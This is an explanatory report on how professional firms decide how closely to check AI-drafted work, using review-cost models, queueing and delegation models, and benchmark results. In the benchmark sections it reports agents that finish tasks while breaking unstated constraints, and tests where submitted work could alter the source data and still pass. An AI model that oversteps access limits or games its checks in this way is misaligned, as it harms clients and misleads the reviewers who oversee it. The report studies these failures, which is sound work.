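# Checking AI work in consulting, law and audit when tasks are novel or ambiguous

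## What makes a professional task hard to hand to AI, and who checks the result

Clients of consulting, law and audit firms often cannot judge the work they buy. A company that pays for an opinion on a contract rarely knows enough to tell a sound opinion from a poor one, so it relies on the firm to check the work before sending it. Firms built that checking around people, with a junior writing the draft and someone more senior reading it. Generative AI, software that produces text or other content in response to a written instruction (a prompt), now does some of the drafting. Firms therefore have to decide which AI outputs a person should check, how closely, and at what stage.

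A well-structured task has a clear goal, complete inputs and an agreed way to tell whether the answer is right. An ill-structured task lacks at least one of these, because it is novel, ambiguous, incomplete or a matter of judgement. Most real assignments have both well-structured and ill-structured parts.

### Simon's account of structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, examined this distinction in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He asked whether ill-structured problems are beyond computer programs in a way that well-structured ones are not, and he listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the moves from one state to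 the next. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might gain about the problem in the same way. Fifth, if the solution acts on the outside world, the representation accurately predicts how the world will respond. Sixth, all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Few problems are fully well structured by Simon's criteria. Even chess falls short, because although every position has a best move in principle, no practical program can compute it. The program maximises an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score may still lose the game. Simon concluded that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ only in degree, and that the degree depends partly on how powerful the solver is. He came close to saying that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has put into a form a solver can work on.

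In a professional firm, the person who writes the prompt is often the one who turns a messy problem into a clearly defined task. If that person defines the task wrongly, an AI system can still complete it perfectly, and a reviewer who checks only the answer will miss the mistake.

Simon's other examples point to a second trap, in which a job is split into fairly well-structured parts but the whole remains poorly structured. When an architect designs a house, or a navy designs a battleship across some fourteen departments, people lose sight of how the parts interact, and a late decision can undo an early one without anyone noticing. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a similar failure in audit. An auditor prompts a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and then combine the results,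 but does not tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall verdict may then be too favourable even if every individual assessment is right.

Proving a theorem is about as well structured as a task can be, but it can still be very hard. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sorts tasks by complexity instead, and its signs of complexity include a need for extensive context or for tacit knowledge that people gain through experience. Complexity in this sense overlaps with lack of structure but is not the same thing. Structure also doesn't determine how well a given AI system will do a task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) argues from an experiment with consultants that tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on different sides of the capability frontier, the uneven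 boundary between tasks on which a system helps and tasks on which it misleads. AI helped with inventing ideas for a new shoe, for example, though that task has no single right answer.

### Four ways to lack structure

A task is novel when it has no close precedent. This matters for a large language model (an AI system that generates text) because everything it has learned comes from its training data. A firm can supply extra documents, but no existing document will answer a truly new question.

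An ambiguous instruction leaves the goal open. In one example from the FRC guidance, an auditor asks a tool to summarise a complex document, with no further instruction. The tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, losing important detail from the parts that matter far more to the audit. Missing information is a different problem, because it can occur even when the instruction is clear. For example, an auditor may give the tool a clear task but upload last year's memo as background when the company has since changed.

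The lack of an agreed right answer is the hardest of the four to remove. Calling the client can clear up an ambiguous instruction, and requesting the current documents can fill a gap. Questions become less novel as courts rule and cases accumulate. But two competent partners with the same complete file can still disagree on questions that depend on forecasts or on how much risk a client wants to bear.

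A consultant can compute a market's size by multiplying the number of buyers by how often they buy and the price they pay. For example, two million households that each buy three times a year at £40 make a market of £240 million a year. Anyone with the inputs can repeat the calculation, though somebody first had to decide which products count as "the market", which is an example of the tidying Simon describes. Choosing which of a company's brands to invest in uses similar calculations, but it also depends on what the owners want and how competitors will react. The results may take years to arrive, and they won't show how the rejected brand would have done.

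In law, finding the notice period in a contract means locating a clause and reading a number, if the file includes any later amendments. Advising on a clause that no court has interpreted means predicting what a judge would do, by analogy with cases about different wording, and two careful lawyers may well disagree.

In audit, matching invoices to orders and delivery records is like finding the notice period in a contract, because the amounts either agree or they don't. Judging whether an asset is impaired is harder. An asset is impaired when the company can recover less from it, by using or selling it, than its value in the books. Suppose a factory is in the books at £10 million, would sell for less than that, and is expected by managers to bring in £1.5 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, that income is worth about £10.1 million today, so there is no impairment. At 10%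 it is worth about £9.2 million, and the company has to record a loss. The arithmetic is well structured, but choosing the rate and forecasting ten years of income require judgment.

Both types can occur in one document. When an auditor looks through sales contracts for signs that a company has misstated its revenue, some signs are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A firm that treats all of this as "contract review" and checks it all equally will probably check the refund clauses too much or the evaluations too little.

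### Five kinds of AI error

The same FRC guidance sorts the failings of language models into five kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: fabricated information | A legal memo cites a judgment that no court ever gave. | Look up the source. |
| Omission: information that should be there and is not | A contract summary leaves out the fee for early exit. | Read the whole source, including the parts that the output does not cite. |
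| Distortion: a misleading account of meaning, emphasis or implications | The directors discussed a sale, and the summary of the minutes has them approving it. | Compare the statement with the passage behind it. |
| Faulty reasoning: an unsupported or illogical conclusion | A report infers from rising sales that a brand is profitable. | Redo the reasoning. |
| Inconsistency: a contradiction within the output, or an unexplained one with earlier outputs | A report puts a market at £240 million on one page and £420 million on another. | Compare the passages, then return to the source to see which is right. |

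Hallucinations and distortions of fact are the easiest errors to catch because the reviewer can check them against a source, provided the output shows where each statement came from. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) count work as incomplete if it gives a correct figure without recording its origin, since the next person cannot verify it.

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, and following the citations leads only to what the AI system included. A reviewer checking a summary can still read the original and look for what is missing. But no source document lists all the risks in a company's accounts, so a reviewer checking a list of them has to work out the risks independently and then compare. Faulty reasoning takes the same effort to catch, because every citation in an argument can be accurate even when the conclusion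 does not follow from them.

The less structure a task has, the more of the checking consists of redoing the reasoning, and the less time the firm saves by using AI. A reviewer under time pressure is tempted to check only the citations.

### How firms already check junior work

Professional firms have long used work by people they do not yet trust to send it out alone. Titles vary, but usually an associate (a junior professional) prepares the work, a manager reviews it in detail, and a partner, typically one of the firm's owners, focuses on the main judgements and is responsible for the result. In audit and law, people often take responsibility for work by signing it. A partner signs the audit report, and a lawyer signs many of the documents that go to court. Consulting reports usually have no equivalent signature, and the partner is accountable to the client through the contract and the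 firm's reputation.

Of the three fields, audit has the most formal rules for checking work. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021) allows the partner who leads an audit to assign procedures to other people, but the partner keeps overall responsibility for quality and must direct the team, supervise it and review its work. The partner must also be involved enough throughout the audit to decide whether the significant judgements are appropriate, so reading only the final draft is not sufficient. In some audits, an engagement quality reviewer also evaluates those judgements objectively by the date of the report. The team keeps an audit file recording the procedures it performed, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it drew, so that a later reader can retrace the work.

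Comparing AI to a junior associate is useful up to a point. A manager knows which associates are careless with numbers, and associates who are out of their depth often show it by writing a hesitant draft or asking questions. AI output gives fewer such signals. Language models can produce wrong answers that users find believable, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues note, and the prose is just as fluent when the content is wrong. A manager can ask the system to explain its answer, but somebody has to check the explanation too.

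Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Researchers studied it in aircraft cockpits and intensive care units well before language models existed, and it affects even people whose only job at that moment is to watch for mistakes. A three-level review chain gives little protection if the manager trusts the tool and the partner trusts the manager.

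### Review and oversight

Review means checking a finished output before anyone uses it, while oversight means checking or authorising an AI system's steps while it is still working. The distinction matters most for agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps without instructions for each one. Such a system can stop at set control points, where a person has to decide or check something before the work continues. The traditional ladder of associate, manager and partner includes both. A manager who checks partway through the work how an associate has understood the question is doing oversight, and a partner who reads the finished report is doing review.

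Oversight can catch a misreading before the system builds many further steps on it. An example from engineering suggests that it is useful mainly for checking how the system interprets a problem. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an AI system that builds computer simulations of engineering problems and stops at intervals for a "proxy engineer", a stand-in for the responsible engineer, to approve its work. Over 18 runs, the system stopped 134 times. The proxy engineer approved the work at 79.9% of these stops and made 27 corrections. Every correction concerned what the problem meant, such as the direction of a load or the shape that a drawing implied, and none concerned the software. The need for corrections varied widely between problems, from none in three rounds for one problem to three or four in every round for another.

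The pattern comes from a single system in a field with firmer answers than law or consulting, and it may not carry over. The figures also count only the mistakes the proxy engineer noticed, so the 79.9% approval rate could reflect excellent work or an inattentive checker.

### Error rate, detection rate and cost

That ambiguity goes away only if we separate three quantities: how often the AI system makes errors, the share of those errors that a check finds (the detection rate), and how much harm an undetected error does. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the client, the court or the audit file.

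If an AI drafts 1,000 contract summaries and 50 contain one error each, reviewers who find 80% of the errors miss 10. If a better model makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers have come to trust it and find only 40% of them, they miss 12, and clients are slightly worse off with the better model. The harm from a missed error varies independently of the error rate and the detection rate. A wrong notice period might make a client pay one more quarter's rent, or lose the right to leave a ten-year lease.

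A check can also miss every error of a kind it wasn't designed to find. Hua and colleagues examined the automated tests for 25 software tasks in a public benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems). They found that in 13 of the tasks, the submitted work could alter the source data and still pass every test. Similarly, a reviewer who only confirms that all the citations exist can miss every other kind of error.

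Quantities such as the detection rate are hard to measure for ill-structured tasks. Computing a detection rate requires knowing how many errors were present. Experts can count incorrect notice periods, but they may disagree about which pieces of advice on an untested clause are wrong.

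## Theory: how much checking is worth its cost

Checking takes hours that a firm could spend on other work, so no firm can check every AI output as closely as possible. The simplest way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it should prevent. A check is worth doing when

chance of an error × detection rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an AI system's contract summaries contain an error, a reviewer finds 80% of those errors, and each error that escapes costs ten hours to put right. Checking a summary then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 24 minutes. (A fuller version would subtract the time it takes to fix the errors that the reviewer finds.)

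The same rule gives a break-even error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with a brief that contains nine figures from company filings. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes. If a wrong figure reaches the client, 10 hours (600 minutes) are lost. A full check is therefore worth the time when the chance of a wrong figure is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo gave these times to AI reviewers in an experiment. The 4.5% rate holds only if a full check finds every wrong figure. If it found only 80%, the break-even rate would be 5.6%.

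The loss from an escaped error is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so Lijo suggests working backwards from the others. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only if the loss from each escaped error is less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. A partner who can't estimate the loss from a wrong notice period may still be able to say whether it would exceed ten hours.

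### How long to review a draft

The simple rule treats a check as something a reviewer either does or doesn't do, but reviewers also decide how long to spend. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model that choice with five quantities:

- π is the chance that the draft contains an error, as the reviewer judges it after a quick look.
- r is the time spent on review.
- κ is the effectiveness of review, meaning how quickly it reduces the remaining risk.
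- K is the loss if an error escapes.
- θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time.

Each hour of review removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so after r hours the risk has fallen to πe^(−κr). At κ = 1, an hour removes 63% of the remaining risk. At κ = 0.25, it removes only 22%. The reviewer picks r to minimise the total cost:

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The term θr is the cost of the reviewer's time, and the rest is the expected loss from an escaped error. More review raises the cost of time and lowers the expected loss. The reviewer should stop when one more minute costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens when θ = κKπe^(−κr). Solving for r gives the best amount of review:

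r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

This is zero when π equals θ/(κK), a threshold Bartolucci and Vivo call π*. Below that level of risk, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so the reviewer should pass the draft unchecked.

Suppose an escaped error costs 100 hours and an hour of review costs just that hour, so K = 100 and θ = 1. The formulas then give these results:

| Effectiveness (κ) | Risk in the draft (π) | Hours of review | Risk left afterwards | Review plus expected loss | Expected loss with no review |
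|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 1% | 2.6 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 | 30% | 3.4 | 1% | 4.4 hours | 30 hours |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.9 | 4% | 4.9 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.25 | 30% | 8.1 | 4% | 12.1 hours | 30 hours |

At κ = 1, the riskier draft is six times as likely to contain an error but gets only about twice as much review. Both drafts end up with the same 1% risk because the reviewer checks each one until the remaining risk falls to the threshold.

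If the AI system's error rate falls from 30% to 5%, the reviewer saves 1.8 hours per draft, but the client gets just as many errors as before. The client benefits only once the error rate drops below the threshold at which review stops. Lijo derives the same result from a similar model. The result assumes that reviewers adjust their effort perfectly, and experiments can test whether real reviewers come close.

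In the lower half of the table, errors are harder to find. The draft with a 30% risk then gets more review, 8.1 hours instead of 3.4, but the draft with a 5% risk gets less, 0.9 hours instead of 1.6.

When each hour of review finds fewer errors, the reviewer needs more hours to make a draft equally safe, but also has reason to stop sooner because each hour is worth less. For the 5% draft at κ = 0.25, the first hour cuts the risk to 3.9%, which saves 1.1 hours of expected loss, barely more than the hour spent. A second hour would save only about 0.9 hours. For the 30% draft, the first hour saves 6.6 hours, so it makes sense to continue.

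As κ falls from 1, review of the 5% draft gets longer, peaking at about 1.8 hours when κ is about 0.54. It then gets shorter, reaching zero at κ = 0.2. So a reviewer who passes a hard-to-check draft after a brief look isn't necessarily being lazy. But the client still gets a draft with a 4% or 5% risk, instead of the 1% that would remain if the draft were easier to check.

Some errors may also survive any amount of review. Suppose the reviewer checks only the cited passages and half of all errors are omissions, which this check can never find. At κ = 1, the threshold doubles to 2% because the reviewer can find only half of the errors. The 5% draft gets 0.9 hours of review, and a 3.5% risk remains. The extra risk comes from the choice of method, and more hours of the same checking would hardly reduce it.

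### When reviewers have a queue

When other work is waiting, an hour of review also delays everything behind it. If this delay raises θ from 1 to 3 in the example above, with κ = 1, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%. The 5% draft then gets half an hour of review instead of 1.6 hours, and the 30% draft gets 2.3 hours instead of 3.4.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate θ from queueing theory, treating the reviewers as a single team that works through tasks one at a time. If the team can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait before it starts on a task is

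W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, m is the average human time per task, and c² measures how much the time varies from task to task (its variance divided by m²). The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 when the team is busy half the time and 9 when it is busy 90% of the time, so a little extra review delays work far more on a busy team than on one with slack.

Review adds to the load, and the load in turn determines the cost of review. Bartolucci and Vivo look for the point at which the two are consistent. In one of their examples, tasks keep arriving at the same rate but risky drafts become more common, and the chance of error above which a draft is checked rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would have got some review before the change but gets none after it.

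Their explanation doesn't depend on anyone being careless or biased. The problem is most worrying when busy periods are also difficult ones, and they give end-of-quarter reporting and urgent legal review as examples. To keep checking steady through those periods, a firm would need spare reviewers or a rule against lowering the standard when the queue grows.

AI drafts can also lengthen the queue by making task times less predictable, because a few long repairs delay all the tasks behind them. In another of the paper's examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that reviewers miss and that comes back as rework. Even with rework included, the average AI-assisted task takes less human time, at 0.85 hours. But if one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes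 with AI, compared with 33 minutes for manual work.

The comparison reverses once tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, and the wait becomes shorter with AI. At 0.9 an hour, the manual team is close to its limit and tasks wait about 5 hours, compared with about 3 with AI. At 1.1 an hour, the team can't keep up manually and has to send at least 61% of tasks through AI to keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

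AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework time is less than the time the task takes by hand. How fast the AI writes its draft doesn't affect this condition. Bartolucci and Vivo didn't fit their model to data from real firms, so their numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of its effect.

### Why delegation can change abruptly

In the queueing model, somebody has already decided which tasks go to AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker decide both how much to delegate and how hard to check. The worker's expected cost per task is

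(1 − d) × H + d × (A + V + q × f × H)

The worker delegates with probability d. Doing the task by hand costs H, running the AI system costs A, and checking its output costs V. The system makes an error with probability q, and the worker detects a share f of those errors. Checking harder raises both V and f. The last term in the brackets is the cost of redoing the task by hand after finding an error.

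The worker weighs this cost against a reward for success and a penalty for failure. At any given level of checking, both the cost and the chance of success change in proportion to d, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating 10% of tasks benefits the worker slightly, delegating all of them brings ten times the benefit. So the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference between two workers can lead them to opposite choices.

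In the paper's main example, a worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI system gets 65% right at no running cost. Delegating without checking saves the effort of doing the task but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.10 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 units. Suppose two workers are both poor at finding AI errors and differ only slightly in how much effort manual work takes them. If that effort is equivalent to 1.45 units for the first worker and 1.35 for the second, the first delegates everything unchecked and gets 65% of tasks right, while the second delegates nothing and gets 75% right.

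The worker who delegates gains only 0.05 units per task. The firm, which has more at stake on each task and bears less of the effort, loses about 2.2 units.

A small improvement in checking skill can also make a worker whose manual cost is 1 unit switch abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking it. Just past the switching point, the worker finds only about 35% of the system's errors, and the success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. Workers who are much better at checking do succeed more often than they would by hand.

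A more accurate AI system can make results worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's cost of unchecked delegation falls from 1.4 units to 0.7. Workers who check poorly and whose manual cost is between 0.7 and 1.4 units then delegate everything unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that costs and benefits grow in a straight line. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which each additional task delegated is harder to fit into the worker's routine. In that version, the worker who gained 0.05 units delegates a quarter of the tasks instead of all of them. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also smooths the change. A real firm would probably see a steep change in behaviour rather than a true jump. In all these versions, the worker's interest still conflicts with the firm's.

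The paper also shows how to estimate the quantities from records, using those of one clinician who read 38 medical cases. The clinician was fully right on 44.7% of cases when working alone and on 39.5% when working with AI, which was right on 36.8%. Working with AI took about a third less time. If the model is correct, these figures imply that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the system's errors. Huang and colleagues present this single record as an illustration rather than a test. A law or audit firm could do the same calculation for tasks with an agreed answer, but it would have to time people working with and without AI and have experts judge the results.

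### Where the assumptions fail

All of these models need an estimate of the chance of error. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer can form one from clues such as vague citations, missing calculations or an unusual request. An openly novel question is itself a clue. Tasks that only look routine are more dangerous, such as reviewing a contract that puts an unusual obligation under a standard heading. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that language models fall back on conventional approaches when a task is new. They are writing about scientific research, but if the same is true of legal or audit work, the draft will look familiar even when the task is new, and the reviewer may not notice that it needs closer checking.

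Underestimating the risk of an error does more harm than overestimating it. Take a draft with a 30% risk, with κ = 1, K = 100 and θ = 1 as before. A reviewer who thinks the risk is 3% spends 1.1 hours on it instead of 3.4 and leaves a 10% chance of an escaped error. Review time and expected loss then total 11.1 hours, compared with 4.4 if the reviewer had estimated the risk correctly. Treating a 3% risk as 30% adds only 1.4 hours to the total. Lijo derives the general formula for this asymmetry and concludes that it is better to trust a system too little than too much.

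A timesheet would give the opposite impression, because it would record the 2.3 hours the overconfident reviewer saved per draft, while the extra errors would turn up later and perhaps in somebody else's budget.

Firms can estimate risk by counting errors instead of guessing, but they need a lot of similar work to do it. If reviewers thoroughly check a batch of drafts and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of drafts. To be that confident that the rate is below the 4.5% break-even rate, it needs about 67 error-free drafts. In another of Lijo's examples, the break-even rate is about 0.85%, and the firm would need 352. This is feasible for a firm that summarises thousands of leases, but not for a question that has come up only once, because there is no batch to check.

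The formulas also assume that checks are independent, which is easy to miss. If two reviewers each find 80% of errors independently, only 4% escape both. But if they work from the same summary and misread the contract in the same way, the second reviewer may find nothing that the first missed, and 20% escape. Huang and colleagues assume independence when they extend their model to several rounds of checking.

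The curve e^(−κr) similarly assumes that a single reviewer is as likely to find a remaining error in the fifth hour as in the first. But someone who misunderstood the clause in the first hour will probably still misunderstand it in the fifth. When Lijo tries other curves, the simple formulas for checking time no longer hold, but trusting the system too much still never makes the work slower or safer.

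Errors can also be linked across drafts. A 5% error rate might mean that five summaries in a hundred have unrelated mistakes, or that there is a 5% chance that a badly written prompt has spoiled all hundred in the same way. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, but the best check is different. Reading one summary closely would probably reveal the bad prompt, but it would reveal very little about the scattered mistakes.

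In these models, the best amount of checking also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the firm loses 100 hours when an error escapes, but the reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss. With κ = 1 and θ = 1, the reviewer's own threshold is 10% instead of 1%. The best choice for the reviewer is then to pass the 5% draft unchecked and spend 1.1 hours on the 30% draft instead of 3.4.

The same thing can happen between a firm and the people outside it. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI looks cheaper than it is if its errors affect customers, auditors or later reporting periods, because the firm never records the extra work. A consulting firm that measures only its own hours would miss a client's bad investment.

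Huang and colleagues consider paying people directly for the effort they put into checking. In their example, this leads more workers to check what they delegate and shrinks the range of workers for whom AI lowers the firm's results. Such payments work only if the firm can observe the effort. Checking a list of citations leaves a record, but thinking about whether an argument holds may not, so a firm could end up paying for the easier kind of checking.

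### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

Feng and Liu argue that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. In their example, reviewing someone else's 200-line computer script can take more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the logic before judging it, while the writer comes to understand it along the way. They expect the problem to grow as the reasoning gets deeper, since a reviewer who skips steps can miss errors that build on each other.

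The argument applies fairly well to advice on a clause that no court has interpreted. A lawyer who writes the advice learns which related cases matter by reading them. To judge the analogies in an AI system's memo, a reviewing lawyer has to read the same cases and also search for others that the system left out. But Feng and Liu's article is a perspective piece and gives no measurements of how long reviewing and writing take.

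However, Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks modelled on real professional work, which suggest that reviewing work instead of producing it saves a lot of time. On a subset of these tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to produce the work and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to review a finished version. But if an expert reviewed every draft, even an AI system that produced perfect drafts instantly could make the process only 3.7 times as fast.

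These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade the work, but a partner might need a different amount of time to check it before signing. Nobody measured how many errors the experts missed, so their reviews may have been quick because they were shallow. The average could also combine tasks that are trivial to check with others where checking takes as long as the work itself.

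I think both sides are right about different tasks, depending on whether the work can be checked without repeating it. A lawyer can take a day to find a helpful court judgment among thousands, but confirming that it exists takes a minute. In the earlier impairment example, recalculating the factory's value is quick, but checking the discount rate means weighing the same evidence as the person who chose it.

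In the table above, with a 30% risk of error and κ = 0.25, review and expected loss total 12.1 hours per draft. Delegating the task to AI is worthwhile only if doing it by hand would take more than that, including the expected loss from the person's own mistakes. At the same risk with κ = 1, the total is 4.4 hours. A task that is easy to check can therefore be worth delegating when a harder-to-check task is not, even if the AI system is equally accurate on both.

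It also suggests that firms should put some of their effort into making AI work easier to check, for example by requiring a source for every figure. Starting again from a 30% risk and κ = 0.25, halving the system's error rate cuts review time from 8.1 hours to 5.3, but the remaining risk stays at 4%. Doubling the effectiveness of review instead cuts review time to 5.4 hours and the remaining risk to 2%. Lijo predicts the same pattern but hasn't tested it.

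## Tests of AI systems: does the error rate rise as tasks lose structure?

The formulas in the previous section require an error rate. Benchmarks can be used for a first estimate, because in most of them an AI system works alone and somebody then grades the result. Scores on professional tasks rose so quickly during 2026 that figures from a year earlier are a poor guide to current systems. Most of the tasks are well structured, though, so the scores mainly reflect performance on structured work. To see how the error rate changes as tasks lose structure, researchers have to remove something from a task.

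### Benchmarks of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. Each task came with its full context in writing and any reference files. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from an AI system and a professional. Graders rated 47.6% of the work from the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better.

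An AI's work can lose such a comparison without containing an error. When other experts reviewed work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic and about another 26% unfit for use. They found nearly half of it usable but weaker than the human version, and in the remaining cases they preferred the AI's work.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject because it covers consulting and corporate law as well as investment banking. Teams of professionals acted out whole projects over five to ten days, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files. The agent had access to everything it needed but had to find it. The experts also listed what a correct answer had to contain, and an agent passed only if an AI judge found that its answer met every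 item. The best system in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time.

The third benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses freelance jobs. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. At launch, the best system scored 2.5%.

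The latest scores come from *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, which created APEX-Agents, and from Scale Labs, which helped develop the Remote Labor Index.

| Benchmark | Best score at release | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
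| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

On multi-hour tasks with complete files and a checkable answer, AI systems have closed most of the gap they had at the start of 2026. But the columns are not strictly comparable, because the newer GDPval score comes from Mercor's own run on 213 public tasks. On 132 new tasks that Mercor added, the same model scored 75.8%. The new tasks may be harder, but developers can also tune their systems to public tasks. A firm's own files are more like the unseen tasks than the public ones.

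APEX-Agents changed in the middle of the year. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the original tasks with 43.5%. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which was cut to 80 tasks per field. Experts audited each task three times to make sure that it had a single correct answer and that the files contained enough to find it. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6%. Bennett and colleagues credit the clearer tasks with raising scores overall, so part of the climb to 84.2% came from adding structure. They also repaired the software tools and replaced the AI judge, so it is hard to say how large that part was.

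Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen less. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which ran with better supporting software than in earlier tests. Opus 5.5 has since reached 21.25%, or 51 of the 240 projects, so a client would still do better with the freelancer on nearly four-fifths of them.

### Removing information from the same task

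Comparing benchmarks reveals little about the effect of structure, because they differ in almost everything else too. Patwardhan and colleagues ran a cleaner test by shortening the GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

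Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this more systematically and with newer models in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or producing a report from a log, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of its constraints.

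| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

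The failure rate rises from about a quarter to at least two-thirds. The last two rows matter most for checking. When the goal is unclear, the agent often doesn't finish, which is easy to see, but when the constraints are unclear, it finishes about as often as before and breaks a rule along the way. Suppose a lawyer forgets to tell the agent that one folder belongs to another client and is off limits. The resulting memo might be complete and well argued, and a reviewer who reads only the memo would have no reason to ask where the facts came from.

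The scores are lower than the agents' behavior warrants. When constraints were missing, the evaluators enforced a rule that the agent had never been given, so a score near zero was almost inevitable. Some of the other failures occurred because the agent stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimated what the success rates would have been with full answers by substituting the same agents' results on the complete tasks. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because the agents rarely asked about constraints.

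The ranking of the models also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led on the complete tasks but finished fourth and fifth out of five, on average, on the incomplete ones. A firm that chooses a system by its score on well-specified tasks may therefore choose badly if its partners give brief, incomplete instructions.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran a similar test on work closer to consulting. Their agents search the literature and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out of their requests, they first logged how three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher rewrote a question, the final version included information the first lacked. Scope, such as the period or population, was missing most often (45% of those cases), followed by precise terminology (37%) and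 preferences about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and had an AI judge score the reports against the original question. Removing the scope or the terminology lowered scores significantly for most agents, while removing the preferences had less effect. But the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so the agents had written properly sourced reports on a slightly different question.

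A reviewer who checks only the citations can miss this kind of error. If a client wants the market for home batteries in Germany but the request doesn't mention Germany, the report may give a figure for Europe that its sources fully support. Only someone who knows what the client wanted can catch the mistake. The study used GPT-5.4 and two smaller models, and later systems may make this error less often.

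### Noticing the gap and asking about it

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents ask about unclear instructions, as a good associate would ask a manager. They took programming and database tasks that leading models could already solve and introduced three to five gaps in each. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defined how short a quick stop was. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of these gaps.

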